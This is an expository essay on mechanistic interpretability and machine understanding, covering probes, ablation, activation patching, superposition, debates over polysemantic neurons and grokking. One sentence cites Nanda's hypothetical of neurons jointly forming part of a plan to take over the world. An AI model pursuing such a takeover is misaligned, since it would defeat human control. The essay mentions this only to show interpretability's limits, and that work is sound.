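Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. "The princess", "the king's daughter" and "la princesse" share no noun, but a model with the concept would respond to all of them with the same feature, a direction in its activation space. The feature should be sensitive, responding to every such description, and specific, responding most strongly only to princesses. Without specificity, a feature for royalty or for women could pass as one for princesses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in one of their models met both conditions.

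The second tier, understanding of the state of the world, connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise. The concept of Marie Curie doesn't imply that she was a physicist, so a model has to store the link. An MLP layer could do this with weights that turn the "Marie Curie" direction into a vector with a large component along the "physicist" direction. These links are fixed after training, but the world changes, and so do the situations that texts describe. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also look for representations that a model updates as it reads. Experiments with the board game Othello have tested for such representations.

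The highest level is principled understanding, which connects many facts through a rule. A model could learn separately that "her" tends to follow "princess", "queen" and "actress", or it could have a circuit that carries the subject's sex to wherever a pronoun is needed, even for subjects that never came before a pronoun in training. Beckmann and Queloz note that such understanding is "crystallized", meaning that the circuit stays fixed once training ends. This leaves open whether a model can discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

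A model can have all three tiers and still not use them. Beckmann and Queloz describe research in which models judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The models were less willing to accept a valid argument about apples and institutions (all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions) than an equally valid one about edible fruit. Researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the implausible content overwhelmed it.

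Merullo and colleagues found a similar mixture by measuring how sharply a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Changing the weights of a mechanism that many inputs share raises the loss sharply, whereas changing those of a mechanism that serves only a few inputs hardly affects the average. Removing the weights with little average effect suppressed verbatim recitation and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from a supplied text.

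Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. If they are right, the question of whether a model understands has no single answer, and researchers have to ask it of each task. Such a mixture could also produce the uneven reliability that Kelly and colleagues measured, although researchers cannot tell from the scores whether it did.

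### When an internal state represents something

All three tiers assume that some internal states represent things outside the network. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree makes no use of it, and nobody would say that the tree has a belief about how old it is. Correlation comes cheaply in neural networks too, since almost anything that affects the input leaves some trace in the activations. Philosophers who work on language models have therefore proposed stricter criteria, which come to roughly this:

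- The state carries information about the thing.
- The model uses that information, in a way that explains why it succeeds at some task.
- The state can be wrong.

In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau reduces much of his field to asking what a network knows and what it uses. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise tie what a state represents to its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it affects.

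The possibility of error is harder to find in a network. Suppose a model reads "The nurse lost", enters the state it normally enters for female subjects, and predicts "her", but the text continues with "his keys". To call the state mistaken, we need to say what it was supposed to indicate. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training determines this. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, and training similarly kept this state because it improved predictions when the subject was female.

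One could object that training rewarded only a lower loss, so the state's function might be just to raise the score of "her", with no reference to anyone's sex. This objection would have some force if the state affected only pronouns. It would have much less if the same state also made "actress" more likely than "actor" and "Mrs" more likely than "Mr", because a single fact, the subject's sex, would then explain effects that would otherwise be coincidences.

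### Probes and interventions

The usual test for information is a linear probe. A researcher collects activation vectors from many sentences, labels each sentence, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. For a vector $x$ the probe computes

$$\text{score} = w\cdot x + b$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the number $b$. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. To invent an example with two dimensions instead of 768, let $w = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $b = -0.2$, with positive scores for sentences about women. If the vector at "lost" in "The princess lost" is $(1.5, 0.5)$, the score is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is correct.

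A linear probe on 768-dimensional activations can separate almost any 769 vectors into any two groups, so only its accuracy on new sentences counts. Even that accuracy can mislead, because the activations may only identify the word "princess", while the probe learns from its training labels that princesses are women. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a safeguard called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps it the same in every sentence, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these random labels, so success on this task measures how much the probe can memorise. An accuracy of 95% at predicting a person's sex would mean little if the control probe reached 93%, but a good deal more if it reached only 60%.

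Researchers probed language models intensively between 2016 and 2019 and, according to Barez and colleagues, produced a rich catalogue of the information in the models' activations. A good probe with a good control shows that information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. If a linear probe fails, the network may still encode the information in a more complicated way.

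To test for use, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they remove something and see what changes. They can delete a whole attention head, or only the part of the activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. In the example, $w$ has length one and $w\cdot x$ is 0.9, so the edited vector is

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w = (0.78,\ 1.04)$$

After the ablation, every sentence gets a score of −0.2, so the probe cannot distinguish women from men. If the probability of "her" after "The princess lost" falls towards that of "his" while other predictions stay the same, the model was probably relying on the ablated direction. If all its predictions get worse, the experiment shows little about what the direction does, because the ablation may have damaged something that every prediction depends on. An ablation can also miss a part that matters, because another part may take over its job.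 It can also put the network into a state that no real text produces.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by swapping activations between two inputs, because the network itself produced each inserted value. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose a network sees two pairs of colours and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural hypothesis is that it first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

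| Run | First pair | Second pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | red, red: match | blue, green: no match | no |
| Input 2 | red, blue: no match | green, green: match | no |
| Input 1 with the first-pair result from input 2 | no match | no match | yes |

The network answers "no" to each input alone. If it answers "yes" after the swap, the swapped activations cannot simply have carried over the other input's answer. This is strong evidence that they hold the result for the first pair and that later layers use it. Geiger and colleagues work through a version of this task with zeros and ones, in a small network built to solve it. In that network, the result for the first pair corresponds to whether two neurons have equal activations, so no single neuron holds it.

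How precisely a swap can identify a cause depends on what is swapped. The whole vector at "princess" contains the word's identity, position and grammatical role as well as the person's sex, so exchanging it with the vector at "prince" would not show which of these affected the pronoun.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $x' = x + \alpha w$. With $\alpha = -2$, the example vector becomes $(-0.1, 1.7)$ and its score becomes −1.3, so if the model uses this direction as the probe does, it should now favour "his". If it does, the direction can influence the output. But experimenters often steer far beyond the normal range. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value. Steering this strong shows what the model does in a state it would never otherwise enter, so showing that the model relies on the feature in ordinary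 use also requires ablation or swapping.

These methods can also test whether a model can be mistaken. An experimenter could collect sentences about men for which the probe outputs "woman", check whether the model wrongly predicts "her", and then correct the model's internal state to see whether that corrects the prediction. If mistakes in the state lead to matching mistakes in the output, it is natural to say that the model was wrong about the subject's sex.

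### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect result may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "A or B" and "A and B" and checking that only the first holds. It could also produce the same outputs by computing "A without B" and "B without A" and checking whether either holds.

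They first found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR correctly on their own. Each had an average of 536 ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fitted the activations, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. Then they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where swaps had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

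When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about swapping. Because networks often spread a variable over many neurons, researchers first transform the activation vector $h$ with an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, then swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform back:

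$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\ \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

Researchers train $\phi$ so that the swaps have the effects that the hypothesised algorithm predicts, then measure how often the swaps do so on new cases. Most allow only rotations, which assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions, though the definition of a correct match doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues show that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof also relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, chiefly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output.

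If every input produces a different activation vector, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the later layers give that answer. The map is then something like Block's lookup table, and the network contributes very little.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their hypothesised algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the effects of swaps matched this algorithm 100% of the time in language models with random, untrained weights. These models could not do the task, so they cannot have been using the algorithm.

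In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. A linear match is therefore evidence, and comparing it with the match in an untrained copy strengthens it. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also join causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps will also miss anything the network stores in a non-linear form. The old argument over how powerful a probe may be now applies to these maps too, and Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody ever resolved it for probes.

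One practical reply to these results, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and neither is a mistake. This is a good answer for an engineer, but it is less satisfying for anyone who wants to know whether a network understands, because a lookup table and a rule can also make identical predictions.

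Another reply is that the examples are too small. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is hardly any difference between knowing the rule and knowing the table. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks than that. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not remove the problem.

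The most promising answer is to set stricter tests for explanations. Geiger and colleagues argue that disputes about which alignment maps to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction. A map that has only fitted its training examples should fail on new kinds of sentence, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Neither test ensures that only one explanation will remain, but claims about understanding are often less detailed than a full algorithm. Two explanations may assign different roles to the neurons while both implying that the network computes whether the first pair matches and then uses the result.

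### Searle's objection

Some philosophers would not accept any of this as evidence of understanding. In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules to choose symbols to pass back. His replies read like those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer likewise manipulates symbols according to their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

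Searle's objection rules out more than Block's. Block objected to one kind of internal process, a lookup table, so his objection would not apply if researchers found concepts and principles in a model instead. Searle considered a program that copies, neuron by neuron, what happens in a Chinese speaker's brain, with the man in the room opening and closing valves in water pipes to imitate the firing. Such a program would resemble a human mind more closely than any feature or circuit could show that a language model does. Searle denied that even this would produce understanding, because it would reproduce the formal pattern of the firing without the brain's power to cause mental states.

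The standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, and interpretability cannot settle the argument, but it may affect how plausible each side seems. The rulebook is easy to picture as a long list of questions and answers, but if following the rules involves keeping track of who did what and working out what follows, it is harder to be sure that nothing understands. Grzankowski thinks the room lacks flexibility and sensitivity to meaning, and that language models are making progress on both because of what happens inside them.

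Some people, including Bender and Koller, argue that understanding requires grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. Evidence can partly satisfy them, but only some of it is in the network. Parameters and activations show how internal states relate to one another and to the model's inputs. Whether those inputs have the right connection to actual bridges and princesses depends on where the training data came from, so researchers also have to examine the data's history.

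There is no agreed account of which physical or computational structures produce conscious experience, so a researcher could describe a network completely and still not know whether it had any. This is a problem for those who think understanding requires experience. Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers of understanding do not require it, so researchers can test whether a network has reached them without settling whether it is conscious.

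## Why can the parameters not simply be read?

Researchers with a copy of a language model can search all of it for concepts and principles. They can print every parameter, rerun the same input as often as necessary, and change any number to see what happens. Neuroscientists, by contrast, record from only a small fraction of a brain's cells and can't measure most of the connections between them. The example model's 67 million parameters fit in a file of about 270 megabytes. That file contains everything the model learned, but nobody can tell why the model predicts "her" just by reading it.

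The file gives the parameters' values but doesn't label the activations they connect, and, as Olah noted, a parameter can't be interpreted without those labels. Someone decompiling a program also lacks the original variable names. Interpreting a network is harder because no programmer chose its variables, and it may not keep each one in its own place, as a program does.

### Different weights, same outputs

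The numbers in the file are also partly arbitrary. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a row of weights in the first matrix, which determines when it becomes active, and a column in the second, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. If we swap two neurons' rows and also swap their columns, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, and no output changes. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of the example model can be ordered in 3,072! ways, a number with more than 9,000 digits. A neuron's position therefore carries no information, and two files can differ at almost every entry but describe the same function.

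Attention allows changes that go beyond reordering. A head's scores depend only on the product of a query and a key, so we can alter the query and key matrices together as long as the products stay the same. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M W_Q x)\cdot\big((M^{-1})^{\top} W_K y\big) = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)$$

Take a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1), whose product is 3 + 2 = 5. If we double the first number in every query and halve the second, and do the opposite to the keys, they become (2, 1) and (1.5, 2). The product is still 5, although every weight in both matrices has changed, apart from any that were zero. (In a model that rotates queries and keys according to position, fewer choices of $M$ work, but doubling all the queries and halving all the keys is one of them.)

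Because of these symmetries, a single query weight has no meaning of its own. They don't make a network unreadable, though, because researchers can study quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the combined matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$.

We have less freedom with neurons, which we can reorder but not blend, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. Suppose the function sets negative numbers to zero. If two neurons receive 3 and −3, their outputs add up to 3, but if we added the inputs first, the output would be zero. A neuron is therefore a distinct unit in the network's computation, unlike an arbitrary direction in the residual stream. If each neuron stood for one thing, researchers could label the neurons and then read the weights between them to learn how one thing affects another.

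### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

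A polysemantic neuron makes the weights around it hard to interpret. Suppose a large weight connects the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron that responds to wheels. The connection makes sense for cars, but through it a cat's face also pushes the wheel neuron towards firing, unless other inputs cancel the effect. To find out whether they do, we would have to look at all the other neurons that feed into the wheel neuron, and many of those might be polysemantic too.

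A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be detecting a shared property that people had overlooked. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that a neuron detecting sleekness, for instance, should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the explainer, experiments that checked for such shared properties found that these neurons responded only to cats and cars, so the combination looked arbitrary.

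*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives two further reasons why most researchers stopped reading neurons directly. Nobody had set a threshold for when a neuron belongs on a list, and findings from one study did not carry over to the next. Researchers instead began to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, on the first model's activations and interpret the second model. The paper points out a drawback of this method, which is that researchers now study the network through another trained model rather than directly.

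### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features could each use an equal mixture of two neurons, which would make both neurons polysemantic even though two neurons can represent two features without overlap.

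Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. But suppose a network has to store three features there. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0),\qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores the features by multiplying each one's direction by its strength and adding the results. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction. The dot product of any two of these directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two.

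If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the correct values of all three features from two dimensions.

The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the threshold each appears at half its real strength. If the second has a strength of only 0.4, its reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the threshold removes it. If all three are fully active, their directions cancel and the stored vector is zero, so all three readings are zero.

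Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features are active at the same time. Suppose each is active with probability $p$, independently of the others and always with strength 1. A network that gives two features a dimension each and always outputs zero for the third has an average squared error of $p$. A network that uses the three overlapping directions has an average squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

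| Chance that each feature is active | Error when the network drops one feature | Error when all three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.0039 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00015 |

At 50% the overlap does more harm than good, but at 1% it reduces the error by a factor of 66. Most things people write about are absent from most sentences, so features of text should usually be at the favourable end of this table.

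Random directions overlap much less in larger spaces, typically by only about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The number of directions that can all be nearly at right angles also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But interference still adds up, and 100 unrelated features active at full strength would typically disturb any one reading by about 0.36.

### The 2022 toy models

This form of the superposition account comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They built networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a threshold like the one above at the output. They set how often each feature was active and how much an error on it counted.

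In one experiment, networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, a network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. Training produced these arrangements because they reduced the error.

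Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks could carry out a simple computation on features in superposition, and suggested that a real network might be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature had its own neuron. If so, each neuron in the real network would help represent many features, and we would learn little from which features shared a neuron.

The experiments showed that superposition can arise when a network has unrelated features and too few dimensions for them, but the experimenters had supplied both conditions. For language models, there is fairly direct evidence at the output, where we know the model must distinguish tokens. The example model has 50,277 token vectors in 768 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes measurements by Yizhou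 Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models represented every token, and the overlaps between token vectors shrank with the models' width at the rate that a theory of strong superposition predicts.

That does not show whether the neurons are also in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks they mostly are not. She expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, polysemantic neurons need another explanation.

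### Cammarata's challenge

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that he and others misread the classic evidence. He looked again at the neuron that responds to cats and cars, and suggests that it might be detecting a single thing, a V shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to dobermanns' faces or snail shells. Researchers had been right to check for a shared property, but wrong to choose sleekness.

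He also re-examined a circuit in *Zoom In* that seemed to show a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he never saw a second example.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and the amount of training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the model lacked room, this change should not have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where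 a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization: a neuron first learns one pattern, then related patterns, then patterns related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history explains this combination, which might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. In a review of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's cases, a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to some apparently random strings in web addresses. When decoded, the strings turned out to contain words with "pr".

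Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns but now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. On this view, researchers have often expected the wrong kind of meaning from neurons, and the useful question is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

### Are the figures comparable?

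In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The project found 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He has since returned to the same model with better tools.

| Study | Neurons examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | Explanation scored well enough at predicting activations | 1.7% |
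| Cammarata, 2026 | Random sample of 500 in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B | One main job for each neuron pole | about 90% |

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can activate strongly in both directions has two poles. In Qwen3-32B, about 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2% to 4% of them. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

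Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, says the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more informative. Its weights have not changed since 2023, so cleaner networks cannot explain the difference between 1.7% and 70%. The difference must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since chance would usually move a figure based on 500 neurons by no more than about four percentage points.

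The standards do differ. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activity on each token. The score measured how well the guesses matched the actual activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. Some low scores therefore reflected poor explanations, which supports Cammarata. But a neuron can have one main function in his sense and still be active in many places that a one-line description would not predict. The standard used for Qwen3-32B also differs in counting poles separately, so a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, can pass as two clean units.

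Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on thresholds. A "Titanic" neuron activates strongly for the ship and more weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. The number of concepts it represents therefore depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single concept.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he finds several of the examples still polysemantic and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Mowshowitz quotes a post that lists Leo Gao, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, among the interpretability researchers who considered the work merely "fine", while people outside the specialty called it historic.

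Nanda's worry about looseness is serious. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy manufactures or grows. The example also shows the danger, because an ingenious person or a language model can find a common theme in almost any list. A proposed theme is credible when it predicts cases other than those that suggested it. The V-shape reading does quite well on this test, since it accounts for both the pool tables and the dobermann. To know what the 90% means, we would need to run a similar test, with fixed thresholds, on a large random sample of language-model neurons. A labelling study of that figure has been announced on inneratom.pages.dev.

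### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, a complete set of labels might not explain a prediction. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Geiger and colleagues' small network had a milder version of this problem. Correct labels for its neurons would have left out the variable that mattered, which was whether two of the neurons were equally active.

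*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November 2026 follow-up paper by Curt Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, or experts. On each token, they kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. They left unchanged an additional expert that processes every token. With 320 of 4,096 neurons kept in each layer, or 7.8%, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

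inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that larger models have more specialised neurons. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.

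Reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than three days without sleep, at one second per label. This figure somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because it counts the neurons needed to keep the loss low, which requires preserving everything about the prediction. A narrower question, such as why the model predicts "her" rather than "his", may involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Attention has a similar problem, since several heads can share one computation.

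### Parts that take over for one another

Removing part of a network can understate how much that part matters, because other parts often compensate. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences like the one in which Kristi gives the mango to Juana. They found three attention heads that copied the right name to the output. When they removed all three, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed much less before the removal took over.

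Similar compensation can occur without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards having spares. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed one attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and later layers partly made up for it. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

A researcher who saw only the 5% drop might conclude that the three heads did almost nothing. Because every part adds its output to the residual stream, the researcher can avoid this mistake by measuring how much a head's output directly raises the score of the right name, apart from its effect on later parts. This method works poorly for parts that act mainly through later layers, because they have little direct effect to measure.

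Removing something can also make it look more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which rats and songbirds lost a learned skill when Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced certain brain areas. But other animals with permanent damage to the same areas recovered the skill without relearning it, so the brain could not have stored it there. The temporary silencing had apparently disrupted other areas that were accustomed to input from the silenced ones.

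### The neuroscience of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a slightly cut-down form, the Atari 2600. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and could see the state of every transistor at every moment.

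First they disabled the transistors one at a time. Nearly half made no difference to any game, and a similar number stopped all three. Some stopped only one game, because it depended on a general-purpose component, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, in a way that the others did not. A researcher who followed the usual reasoning could have wrongly concluded that a transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* was devoted to that game.

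Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular sights. They found some, but these transistors had no specific role in producing brightness. Other analyses picked out real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. None of these analyses revealed how the chip works. An engineer would explain that in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

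The study justifies caution about ablations and correlations, and the chip's transistors are an extreme example of parts that are easy to describe individually. But the study doesn't show that every method would fail. Jonas and Kording did not try a method available to interpretability researchers, which is to swap activations between carefully matched inputs and check whether the effects fit a specific algorithm. Researchers would first need to think of the right algorithm, though, and no engineer can supply it for a language model.

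### Fractured and entangled representations

A language model may also have no tidy design to discover. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raised this possibility in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They compared small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose their favourite images and the program made small random changes to the networks that drew them. For each of these networks, Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to produce another that drew almost exactly the same picture.

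In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the conventionally trained network, changing single weights distorted the picture in ways that corresponded to no part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits what should be one thing into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be independent. They suspect that large models have the same defect, and that it would make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

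The comparison shows that a network can produce perfect outputs without an orderly internal structure, even when such a structure is possible. It is much less certain that the same holds for language models. A network that only has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from a separate control for the mouth, since the mouth never moves. A language model has to predict text about princesses, actresses and queens in millions of different sentences, so a mechanism shared across them would lower its loss. The Picbreeder networks came from long sequences of different images, which may have favoured parts that could vary independently.

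## Can a learned algorithm be recovered from a small network?

Researchers have worked out the algorithms that a handful of small networks learned. The most studied case is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

### Memorising first, generalising later

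In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of such operations. Each number was a separate token with no digits or other structure, so a network could only learn how 3 and 5 were related from the equations that contained them.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made hardly any progress until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking. It happened when the training data were barely sufficient. With more of the table, accuracy on the two parts rose together. For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

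A network answers its training questions equally well before and after it groks. Its method must have changed, though, and researchers can look inside the network for both the old and new methods.

### Addition with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those pairs quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

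The algorithm they found is easier to follow modulo 7. Imagine the numbers 0 to 6 evenly spaced around a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. The embedding represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, so 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). As the numbers increase, these values rise and fall in waves. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs in the way that the trigonometric identities for a sum of angles require:

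$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y \approx 0.62$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y \approx 0.78$$

The point (0.62, 0.78) represents 1 on the circle, because eight steps around a circle of seven positions end one step past the start. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi(8-c)/7)$, which is highest when $8 - c$ is a multiple of 7.

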